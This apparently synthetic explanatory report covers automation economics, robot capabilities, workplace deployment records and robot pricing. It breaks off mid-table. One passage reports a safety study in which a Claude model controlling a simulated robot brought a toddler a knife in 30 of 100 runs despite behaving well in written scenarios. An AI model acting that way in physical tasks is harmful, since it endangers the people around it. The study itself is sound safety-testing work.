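# Which physical work will stay human as AI directs more of the economy?

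## What decides whether a person or a machine does a physical task?

Automation is the use of machines, including software, to do work that people used to do. It has reshaped farms, factories and offices since the Industrial Revolution, and so far people have kept some of the old work and found new work alongside it. Robots bring automation to physical work such as lifting, driving, repairing and nursing. *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study of the US labour market by the AI company Anthropic, defines a robot as any autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, which includes self-driving taxis as well as factory arms. It estimates that physical tasks take up a little under half of American working hours.

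Robots come in a few basic forms. An industrial arm is a jointed robot that stays in one place, usually with a tool or gripper at its end. A mobile robot moves around on wheels, tracks or legs. Examples include self-driving cars and the robotic carts that carry goods across warehouses. A humanoid is a mobile robot with arms and a roughly human shape, on legs or a wheeled base. Arms work best where a firm has built the workplace around them, while the hope is that humanoids could use the stairs, shelves and tools that people already use. Humanoids are also the newest commercially. Tesla's Optimus was in early production in November 2026, according to *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026).

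### Why economists count tasks

A warehouse packer fetches cartons, fills and tapes them, reads labels, clears jams and tells the driver when an order is short. A machine may do one of these well and another not at all, so economists ask which tasks a machine can do rather than which jobs. A task is a single activity within a job, and O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists about 19,000 of them.

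The approach took hold with *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), a study of how computers had changed American work. The paper calls a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, as with moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. A task is nonroutine if people can do it without being able to state the rules, as with driving through city traffic. In the paper's model, the falling price of computing leads firms to hand routine tasks to machines, and people shift toward nonroutine ones.

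To test this, the three economists matched the Labor Department's descriptions of occupations with employment data from 1960 to 1998. Industries that relied more on routine work in 1960 adopted computers more. By the economists' estimate, an industry whose share of routine work was 10 percentage points higher ranked 19 points higher in computer use by 1997. But that share accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in computer use between industries. Routine work shrank after 1970 in both offices and factories. The economists estimated that the change in tasks can explain 60% of the shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that contribution came from changes within occupations, which a count of job titles would have missed.

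Whether a task is routine depends on where it is done as well as what it involves. Autor and colleagues noted, following the economist Herbert Simon, that firms can often automate a manual task that seems to need vision and judgement if they control the surroundings tightly enough. For example, a machine doesn't need to search for a windshield that always arrives at the same spot and angle.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat tasks as the basic unit of production. Making and selling a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, transport and accounting, and either labour or capital can do each. Their model ranks tasks by how much better people are at them than machines. Machines can do the tasks up to some point in the ranking, and only people can do the rest. Automation moves that point up, as when factory robots took over welding, painting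 and assembly from the 1980s on. New tasks extend the ranking at the human end. They report that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed, so a list of today's tasks is an incomplete guide to what people will do later.

### The cost rule

Being able to do a task does not settle who does it. In the version of the model that Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024), in *Tasks At Work*, set out, each task goes to whichever worker or machine can produce a unit of it most cheaply. With one kind of worker and one kind of machine, the person keeps the task as long as

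wage per hour ÷ worker's output per hour < machine's cost per hour ÷ machine's output per hour.

The same rule covers tasks that current machines cannot do, because a machine that produces nothing has an infinite cost per unit.

Suppose a worker earns $24 an hour and packs 60 boxes an hour, while a robot costs $10 an hour and packs 20. Each box costs 40 cents when the person packs it and 50 cents when the robot does, so the person keeps the task even though the robot is cheaper by the hour. The same comparison can be made in human-equivalent hours. A human-equivalent hour is the amount of acceptable work a person does in an hour. The robot needs three hours to pack 60 boxes, so a human-equivalent hour of its work costs $30, compared with $24 for the worker.

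The robot would match the packers' cost per box if it packed 25 boxes an hour, if its cost fell to $8, or if packers' wages rose to $30. If one in ten of its boxes is packed badly, the robot packs only 18 good ones an hour, at about 56 cents each, and the firm still has to pay someone to redo the others. Location can matter as much as engineering. The same robot would be cheaper than packers where they earn $32 an hour and far more expensive where they earn $12. The robot's $10 hourly cost has to include everything from purchase to repair, so it won't stay fixed, and wages also shift as automation spreads.

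When a robot and a worker cost about the same, a small saving can shift a lot of work from one to the other. If the robot packs a box for 39 cents and a worker does it for 40, the firm saves only one cent per box by switching, but the robot takes over all the packing. Acemoglu and colleagues give this as one reason automation can greatly change who earns what while adding little to productivity.

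The rule treats a person and a machine as perfect substitutes within each task, which Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In real workplaces, tasks often come in bundles that are hard to separate. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the Anthropic study, gives the example of welding. A robot with cameras and AI can weld, but automating the surrounding work as well (moving large parts, climbing ladders, checking quality) would cost about five times as much as a person. However, a machine need not copy everything a person did. Autor and colleagues pointed out that cash machines took over much of the work of bank tellers without verifying signatures or making conversation. A firm can often redesign a task so that a machine can do it, but the robot's cost then includes the redesign.

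### From a demonstration to a workplace

News about robots often fails to distinguish four milestones that can be years apart: a robot does a task in a demonstration, it does the task reliably, it does it more cheaply than a person, and firms adopt it.

A demonstration is weak evidence that a robot is ready for regular work. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to suit the robot, with edits that make it look faster and steadier than it is.

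Robots' reliability depends heavily on the setting. According to 최, the Anthropic study separated tasks that robots can do only in spaces designed for them, such as an assembly line, from those they can do in a fairly orderly warehouse or on an unpredictable public road. It found that robots can do about three-quarters of physical tasks, but mostly in limited settings. These tasks are "exposed", meaning that a machine could do them in some setting, whatever the cost.

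A machine is cost-competitive for a task if it can do the task at the same cost as a person or less. Exposed physical tasks make up 34% of US working hours in Anthropic's estimate, but robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks.

Firms may not buy a robot even when it is cheaper than a worker, because customers prefer a person, a regulator has not approved it, or the firm would have to reorganise the whole site to use it. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, gives two examples of slow adoption. Waymo, the self-driving car company, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and factories took about 40 years to replace steam with electric power. Waymo spent some of that time making its cars reliable, so the factories are the clearer example. Firms can also adopt robots early and run them at a loss to learn from them, so the presence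 of a robot on a factory floor doesn't prove that it is profitable.

### Moravec's paradox

Machines are far more capable at some tasks than others, and the pattern surprised early AI researchers, who expected chess and logic to be the hard problems because clever people found them hard. Moravec (1988) observed in *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but could barely match a one-year-old at perception and movement, if at all. A chess robot, for example, can choose a winning move more easily than it can pick up the piece. Other researchers, including Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky, made similar points in the 1980s, but the observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

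Moravec, a roboticist, offered an evolutionary explanation. Seeing and moving draw on roughly a billion years of evolution, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at the older skills that they do not notice how hard they are.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, pointed out that how long ago a skill evolved does not fully explain how hard it is for machines, because basic communication is also ancient and computers exchange information far faster than people do. He added a second condition, that getting better at the skill must have greatly improved survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions, and mathematics meets neither. He also proposed a rough test based on how much people differ in ability. Most people perform at similar levels in skills that evolution has refined, so a wide gap between typical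 and outstanding performers may mean that AI will manage the task early. On this reasoning, which he called speculative, he expected research, software engineering and parts of senior management to be automated before car repair, plumbing or surgery.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) uses the idea to score the 19,000 O*NET tasks. AI models rated each task on how much people differ in performing it, how much unwritten know-how it needs, how much training data exists, and how much better the brain's methods are than AI's. Management, science and engineering scored as most open to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as least. The scores correlate at 0.72 with an earlier index of what language models can do, but that index also relied partly on a language model's ratings. Schaal's ranking is better read as a consistent application of the theory than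 as a test of it.

Narayanan argues that the paradox has no predictive power. He says nobody has tested it, and that it looks true because of which tasks researchers choose to discuss. They find it uninteresting to discuss the many tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, or the many that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Among the tasks that remain, whatever is easy for one seems to be hard for the other. He also notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when deep learning suddenly improved object recognition. Robotics could see a similar jump, so he calls it false comfort to assume that progress there must be slow.

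That is a good argument against treating the paradox as a law, but it does less to challenge the record so far. In September 2026, Newman described AI progress as rapid but almost entirely limited to work done inside a computer. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) shows the gap within single AI models. The researchers put five of Anthropic's Claude models through six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but when controlling a robot they often misread their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates don't show how often models would fail in ordinary use, but the drop in performance came from having to see and act.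 The gap may be closing, though, as the paper also cites cases from the past year in which a general-purpose AI model beat leading purpose-built robot models at handling objects.

### AI-directed labour

If AI masters planning before robots master handling objects, software will make the decisions and people will carry them out for a period. AI-directed labour is physical work that people do while an AI system decides what they do, when and how. In a warehouse, the system might choose the next shelf, the route and the order of the items, while a person walks, reaches and lifts. Computers directed some physical work before today's AI. Autor and colleagues mentioned on-board computers that directed taxis, taking over a routine part of the work while the driver still drove.

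The cost rule suggests why AI could take over directing physical work before robots take over doing it. Planning a warehouse's day means processing information, which needs no motors, grip or spare parts. Once the software works at one site, a firm can run it at many others for little extra cost, but someone has to build, install and repair every additional robot.

Anthropic's trials with a robot dog give some idea of how quickly the informational side can improve. In August 2025, the company's best Claude model could not do the test tasks alone and got stuck on connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a newer model, working without help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at all the tasks the participants had completed. The human teams were not robotics experts, which makes the model look better by comparison, and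 Ilie and colleagues add that language models are still far from solving robotics.

Erdil expected that AI would make managers far more productive but that people would keep the jobs, partly for legal and social reasons and partly because good data on management are scarce. Much AI-directed labour may therefore have a human supervisor who passes on or approves the AI's instructions.

The arrangement in which computers direct physical work and people do it may not last. In 2003, driving in city traffic was a standard example of work that computers could not do. Self-driving cars now carry passengers, and Anthropic lists driving among the jobs most exposed to robots. Computers began driving taxis within about two decades of beginning to direct taxi drivers. That timeline may not apply to work like plumbing, which requires hands, as a self-driving car does not.

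## Which physical tasks can robots do today?

Robots are good at getting from one place to another, as in driving. They can also move objects around reliably in spaces that a firm has arranged for them, but they still often fail at most other work with objects, such as plumbing. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a detailed survey published in February by the research group Epoch AI, assessed 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, judging each by whichever robot did it best. It counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. This excludes most robots now in factories, which repeat scripted motions, and teleoperated robots, which a person controls from a distance.

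They put each task into one of five classes of readiness:

| Class | Meaning | Tasks in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
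| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the skills fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role | Transporting a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven value and adequate safety and quality | Picking and placing varied items; manoeuvring underwater |

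The classes partly depend on how Rivière and Denain defined the tasks. To pass at cooking, a robot has to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. A robot can pass at laundry even if it takes ten times as long as a person and skips any shirt that needs unbuttoning. A looser definition of cooking would probably put it in a higher class, since a robot called Zippy already cooks meat for chefs at roughly 60% of human speed, after people have peeled and cut the ingredients.

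A low class can also mean that robots have done only part of the job. Tesla's Optimus picked up a trash bag and dropped it into an outdoor bin, but it did not take the bag out of an indoor bin, close it or carry it anywhere. At Berkeley, a robot held the planks of a simple IKEA shelf in place while a person drove all the screws.

### Reliability, speed and transfer

Warehouse robots that pick varied items succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%, according to roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed. Laundry robots do worse. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. It also reported an average success rate of about 52% on household challenges proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, such as opening a lock with a key. The difference between 95% and 99.9%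 matters a great deal in regular work, because a robot that folds 500 shirts a day would botch 25 of them at 95% but only one every two days at 99.9%.

Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but the gap varies widely, even among laundry tasks. Physical Intelligence's robots took about five times as long as a person to fold a towel, at least ten times as long for jeans, and about 20 times as long for an inside-out T-shirt. Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day, and one at home can work while its owner is out. This argument is stronger for faster robots, since in 20 hours a robot three times slower than a person does almost seven hours' worth of human work, while one ten times slower does two.

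They consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, a robot's ability to do a task with objects or in places it was not trained on. Most demonstrations don't test it. When Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, for example, it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that the company had trained it on that lock. A locksmith's robot would have to cope with any lock. In a factory, a robot that can do one task in one place also has to compete with purpose-built machinery, which is usually faster and more reliable.

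Laundry and tidying were the exceptions in February. One of Physical Intelligence's models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not been trained in. Another, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied new homes almost as well as a model trained in the new homes themselves, though it often failed on the first try.

### Why navigation is ahead

Rivière and Denain say robots are better at navigation than at handling objects mainly because navigation allows more error. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. A robot that handles objects also has to control how hard it pushes and grips, while one that is moving around mostly has to avoid touching things. Navigation skills learned in simulation also carry over to the real world more reliably, so developers can do more of the training on computers.

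Engineers can also suit a robot's body to the terrain, using wheels for flat floors, four legs for rough ground and propellers for air or water. Thousands of autonomous trucks from Caterpillar and Komatsu haul material at remote mines with little human oversight. Underwater robots inspect pipes and cables in place of divers.

Robots are still limited in where they can travel and for how long. Delivery robots work in small zones within a few cities, and the wheeled ones occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground.

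Warehouse picking is the main case in which robots handle objects as dependably as they navigate. Firms achieved this by controlling the robots' surroundings, as Herbert Simon had suggested. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows items, works in a zone without people and requests human help in the rare cases it can't handle. A construction site or a family kitchen changes too often for a firm to arrange it around a robot.

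### How robots learn to handle objects

Robots that have to handle varied objects now mostly rely on robot foundation models, which are AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to control robots in many tasks. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a language model that could also interpret images and trained it to produce robot actions directly. Roboticists call such systems vision-language-action models because they turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

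Companies disagree about what the broad training data should be. Some start with a model trained on text and images from the web, while others start from video generation, simulation or recordings of real robots. There is no dataset of physical movement comparable to the internet, so developers have looked for cheaper substitutes. For *RDT2*, a general-purpose robot model, researchers collected more than 10,000 hours of household demonstrations from people using a portable hand-held device. The robot company Figure reports in *Introducing Helix 02* that it trained its humanoids' balance controller entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 virtual environments at once.

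In a 2025 experiment with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, data from robots in many homes helped the model handle new situations more than web data did. The company trained versions of the model that each left out one part of the training data. On tests that resembled its training, the full version succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 82% without web data and 57% without data from robots in many other homes. Web data helped more in unfamiliar cases, where the full version followed instructions 94% of the time, compared with 80% without web data and 33% without the data from other homes.

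After the broad training, developers adapt the model to a particular task. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how its partners did this for tasks involving garments, food and factory parts. They collected demonstrations, trained the model on them, tested it on the robot, and used the failures to decide what to demonstrate next, such as when an ingredient didn't stay in a scoop or a part landed in the wrong position. One partner, Almond, took four days of this to get its two-armed robot to smooth the edges of metal spacers.

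The amount of training data needed varies a lot. Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data for most of Holson's challenges. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe in an easy setting, where it succeeded 70% of the time. It used 3,000 for a messier setting, where the robot succeeded 40% of the time. Adapting a foundation model seems to work at least as well as training a separate model for each task. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison in which an adapted model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks, across 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation.

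### Chores in unfamiliar homes

The strongest test of transfer since February comes from Figure, which released a model called Helix 2.5 in September 2026. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoid do three chores: put away 13 to 15 toys in a living room, make a bed, and fold towels into a basket. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report, the robot got no credit for a partly finished chore, and a trial failed if a person had to step in even once for safety. Figure had trained the model on the three chores elsewhere, so the test covered new homes and objects but not new kinds of work.

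The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). An otherwise identical version, trained on the same data on the chores but not pretrained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour, succeeded 9% of the time. This is good evidence that robots can learn physical skills from recordings of people. Such recordings are much easier to gather than robot data. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that more than 90,000 people contribute to Figure's collection each week.

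Helix 2.5 needed half as much data on the chores as Figure's previous model. It succeeded as often in unfamiliar homes as the previous model had at a single site where Figure had collected training data.

Figure ran the test itself, though the evaluation was blind. The robot was also still slow at some tasks. In the company's videos, it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, though it cleared a living room in about a minute and a half with a person handing it the basket, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

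In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) judged that the results leave a substantial gap between demonstrations and dependable household work. A simple calculation supports this. If each chore succeeds 56% of the time and failures are independent, a household that wants all three done daily would get them on fewer than one day in five. Tidying and laundry now have much better evidence of transfer, but trials in rented homes do not yet count as a pilot deployment on Epoch's scale.

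### General AI models as robot controllers

Robots may not need specialised models. Over the past year, several groups have connected general AI models, the kind people use for writing and coding, directly to robots.

The results in mid-2026 were mixed. In Anthropic's trials with a robot dog, the Claude model that had been much faster than the human teams still failed the final task, programming the dog to fetch a beach ball. Ilie and colleagues write that it could get the dog behind the ball but not control the push. With a hand-held controller and some practice, people could nudge the ball back because they saw it drift and corrected their next move.

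*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models from several companies on a wider range of robots and found that how a model was connected to the robot mattered as much as which model it was. When models had to direct the movements of a simulated arm themselves, in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, the best one finished 5.5% of the time and many never did. All the models did far better when they supervised a policy, a separate neural network already trained to move the arm. They still did worse than the policy alone, because they overrode good moves. Their supervision was more useful on three new tasks that the policy could not do alone, where the strongest model sometimes succeeded.

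Berman and colleagues traced many of the failures to models losing track of where things were. A simple tool that gave the model the distance to a chosen point raised one model's success rate with the arm from 6% to 32% on ten tasks. With a real robot dog, no model completed one loop of the office corridors. One model walked the dog into a trash can, which the dog then dragged for a couple of metres, and another steered it toward a glass door because the target was reflected there.

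The models were also too slow to control a legged robot in real time. Keeping one upright would take about 83 commands a second, and the models could issue fewer than one, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model generated its next command.

A new generation of models arrived in September. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a real robot arm to put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, with no specialised robot training. Williams's *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) reports that Astra also used a cheap arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and that the results were very good after five iterations. In Toropov's *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026), a two-armed robot that had to select the right object succeeded 90% of the time with Astra and 30% with conventional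 control software.

The general models were still behind on complicated movements in October. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reported that four of them beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space in a simulated contest called RoboColiseum, but all four trailed a specialised model on tasks such as opening doors, pouring and stocking goods.

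Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems, tracks five benchmarks in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. By late November, general models held the top two places in an index the company runs. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks in tests on real robots remain unsolved.

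Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model could practise a task five times and keep its notes before attempting it in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. In every navigation trial, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package, so general models, too, are better at navigation than at handling objects.

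### The unsolved tasks since February

Several of these tests overlap with tasks that Epoch placed in its two lowest classes. Progress has been quickest in precise insertion, at least in simulation. On Playground's precision tasks, the best system's odds of beating an older robot model showed no measurable improvement in the year to August 2026, then rose 21-fold in three months. Those odds don't convert directly into a success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra also fitted a part onto a cart correctly in all ten simulated attempts. Real objects have been harder. In September, GPT-6 Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 attempts, using the same kind of control that had worked for the block and bowl.

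Most of the evidence on robots plugging in cables involves connectors that are easy to reach. Rivière and Denain cite a robot that inserted four kinds of rigid connector without a failure, at 27 seconds each. The Chinese battery maker CATL has humanoid robots plugging flexible cables into battery packs. Working inside a cramped PC case is harder, because the robot can't see well and has to route cables through narrow gaps.

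General models have brought less progress in kitchen work. In Artificial Analysis's test, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. By February, Figure's specialised system had already loaded glasses, bowls and plates, though not forks or knives, at about 40% below human speed. In RoboColiseum, a general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. When the researchers told it to use the handles, it lifted the pot with both arms. Such mistakes may be fairly easy to fix, but a cook also has to work to time, and Rivière and Denain point out that many cooking errors can't be undone.

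Artificial Analysis included watering plants among the ten tasks in its test and limited how much the robot could spill. Earlier, a Chinese company had shown a humanoid that watered plants at about half human speed and got water on the leaves and the floor. Neither Figure's home trials nor Artificial Analysis's test included assembling furniture or taking out the trash.

### Records from workplaces

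A robot in regular use has to work reliably for weeks, handling whatever it encounters. The data below show how much firms have disclosed about this reliability. Figure's package run is a demonstration, included for comparison.

| Robot and task | Length of run | Speed compared with a person | Success rate | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Vulcan, picking and stowing warehouse items | Not stated | Close to equal on each item | Over 99% | Roboticists' estimate for warehouse robots of this kind, from Rivière and Denain |
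| DYNA, folding napkins | 24 hours, over 850 napkins | About 60% | 99.4% | No outside tester named |
| DYNA, folding towels for 10 commercial clients | Three months, over 200,000 towels | Not stated | 99% passed quality checks | No outside tester named |
| CATL's humanoids, plugging in battery connectors | Not stated | Equal | 99% | CATL |
| Figure 02 at BMW, handling car parts | Over 90,000 parts | Not stated | Not stated | No outside tester named; totals from Fox |
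| Figure's humanoid, sorting packages | One hour | About 25% | 95% | Figure for success; Rivière and Denain for speed |

DYNA Robotics has the best record for sustained work with soft objects. Its robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, or about one every 100 seconds. The reported speed of 60% of a human's implies that a person takes a full minute per napkin, which would be slow unless the fold was elaborate. The towel-folding record is more persuasive because paying clients were using the results, but towels and napkins are uniform, unlike a household's laundry.

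Humanoid robots in car factories have a thinner record. At BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure 02 handled more than 90,000 components and contributed to over 30,000 vehicles. That is about three parts per vehicle, which suggests a narrow, repetitive job. These totals show that the robot did real work, but not how it compared with a human worker, because they leave out its hours, its errors and the help it needed.

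The human help that robots need can be easy to miss. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person could, but an employee first has to bring it to the right place. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots for eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, and says that many unusual situations required teleoperation. This hardly matters if one person can watch over 20 such robots, but if each robot needs its own operator, the firm has only moved the worker elsewhere.

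Robots are spreading to less orderly places, in small numbers. Actor, a partner of Physical Intelligence, has an autonomous wheel loader in commercial use in Utah that scoops material into dump trucks with nobody in the cab. By June 2026, the delivery-robot company Robot.com had placed nearly 40 wheeled humanoids with about a dozen customers, according to 凤凰网's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). One, at a New York golf course, loads food into delivery robots and helps staff pack orders.

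## How fast are robots and robot hands getting cheaper?

Prices of industrial arms have fallen slowly, by roughly 3 to 5% a year before adjusting for quality. Prices of four-legged robots and humanoids have fallen much faster since 2023. However, most of the drop in humanoid prices came from smaller models and lower profit margins, and production costs have fallen far less. Hands remain expensive because they fit many small motors and sensors into little space.

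A robot's "price" can mean several things. A list price is what the maker advertises, usually for the most basic version. An average selling price is the maker's revenue divided by the number of robots sold, so it includes options and more expensive models. Production cost is what the maker spends on parts, labour and factory overheads. Forecasts and targets are often much lower than any of these. None of these figures includes what a buyer pays to install, supervise and repair the robot.

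### Industrial arms

Robot arms have the longest price record. In *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) tracked the price of industrial robots in six rich countries, using data from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. The price fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, or 4.5% a year. Adjusted for quality, it fell by about 80%, or 10% a year. Under this adjustment, a robot that does twice as much for the same money counts as having halved in price.

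Recent work assumes a slower decline. The Anthropic study extends past trends in robot prices, and 최 reports that these prices fell about 3% a year. After ten years, a $50,000 robot would cost about $36,900 if prices fell 3% a year, $31,500 at 4.5% and $17,100 at 10%.

The right rate of price decline to use depends on whether the buyer can use the extra quality. If a conveyor brings an arm only 20 boxes a minute, an arm that could handle 40 is worth no more to the firm, and the unadjusted price is the better guide. For a firm that can keep the faster arm busy, the effective decline is closer to the 10% rate.

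The figures from 1990 to 2005 also predate China's rise as a robot supplier. China exported more industrial robots than it imported for the first time in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Competition from Chinese makers could push prices down faster than in that earlier period, though export totals alone don't show that it has.

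### Mobile robots

One of the most detailed public price records for mobile robots is *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), the share prospectus of Unitree, a Chinese company that makes four-legged robots and humanoids. It covers legged rather than wheeled robots and gives revenue, production costs and units sold, which are more informative than advertised prices. The table converts yuan amounts at about 6.9 to the dollar and calculates average cost by dividing total production cost by robots sold.

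| Year | Four-legged robots sold | Average price | Average cost | Humanoids sold | Average price | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,121 | $5,500 | $3,100 | 5 | $86,000 | $10,600 |
| 2024 | 7,136 | $4,700 | $2,300 | 412 | $37,700 | $11,600 |
| 2025 | 23,037 | $4,400 | $1,900 | 5,215 | $24,100 | $8,900 |

Unitree's average price for a four-legged robot fell by 21% in two years, while its average production cost fell by 39%. The company kept part of the saving, so its gross margin on these robots (the share of revenue left after production costs) rose from 44% to 57%. The price had barely changed the year before. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* gives an average price of 38,600 yuan (about $5,600) for 2022.

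Some of the fall came from customers buying more of a cheaper robot. Unitree says its Go2, a consumer model, made up a larger share of sales in 2024. But it also says better production methods and larger volumes reduced the cost of its main products.

These savings would only partly carry over to wheeled robots. A four-legged robot typically has 12 motors, three in each leg, while a simple wheeled robot can drive on two, so cheaper motors help the wheeled robot less. Cheaper sensors should help both. Unitree designs its own lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and says this has made the sensor smaller and cheaper.

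### Humanoids

The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, from $86,000 to $24,100, while the average cost fell by only $1,700. The 2023 price is a poor baseline, though, because Unitree sold just five humanoids that year, when buyers had few alternatives. The company says this batch is not comparable with later years.

From 2024 to 2025, Unitree's average price per robot fell by 36% and its average cost per robot fell by 23%. In dollars, lower costs account for about a fifth of the fall in price, and the rest reduced Unitree's gross profit on each robot.

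Unitree gives two reasons for the lower prices. The G1, a medium-sized humanoid launched in May 2024, costs less to make than the full-sized H1 and soon outsold it. Unitree also cut prices in 2025 as more rivals entered the market. The shift to the G1 lowered the average cost as well, so the 23% fall probably overstates how much cheaper any one model became to build.

Prices could fall much further without any technical progress. Unitree's gross margin on humanoids was still 63% in 2025. UBTech, a rival that also makes other kinds of robots, had an overall margin of 38%. At that margin, Unitree could have sold its average humanoid for about $14,000 instead of $24,100. Unitree warns investors that competition and weaker demand from robot rental firms may force it to lower prices.

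List prices are lower than these averages. When Unitree filed for its share sale, its G1 started at 85,000 yuan (about $12,300), according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. The R1 Air, a newer and more compact humanoid, started at 29,900 yuan (about $4,300). Yicai puts comparable foreign robots at $30,000 to more than $130,000. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 are similar, at $13,500 for the G1, $20,000 for 1X's home robot NEO, and $130,000 for Figure's humanoid.

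Unitree's average selling price in 2025 was about twice the G1's starting price, so many customers must have paid for a larger model or a better-equipped version. A budget based on the advertised price of a basic humanoid could therefore be far too low.

### Why a cheaper model may not be a cheaper robot

The average price of robots can fall even if no robot becomes cheaper. Suppose a company sells 100 large robots at $60,000 each. The next year it sells another 100 at the same price, plus 900 small ones at $15,000 each. The average falls from $60,000 to $19,500, although a customer who needs the large robot still pays $60,000.

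Measuring whether robots of equal ability are getting cheaper requires tracking the price of the same model, or of models that can do the same work. The R1 Air's starting price is about a third of the G1's, but the R1 Air is smaller. A robot that can't reach a shelf or lift a full carton can't replace a worker who does those tasks, however low its price.

The basic version may also lack parts that physical work requires. Unitree sells dexterous hands separately, so the starting price may not include them. Most of its humanoids go to research, teaching, performances and similar uses. A university laboratory can use a robot that walks well and accepts new software, even if it couldn't do warehouse work.

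Hardware prices can also understate progress. In Figure's home trials, broad pretraining greatly raised the success rate on the same kind of robot. A buyer would get far more work from the better-trained version, but an index of list prices would not change. Such software improvements could matter more than several years of falling hardware prices.

### What the parts cost

Actuators, the units that move a robot's joints, are the largest expense in a humanoid. Each one usually combines an electric motor, a gearbox, control electronics and sensors. A humanoid's body needs 25 to 35 of them, according to *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the consultancy Roland Berger.

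The study models what parts would cost in 2035, for an advanced humanoid of roughly adult size and a smaller entry-level one:

| Parts | Advanced humanoid | Entry-level humanoid |
|---|---|---|
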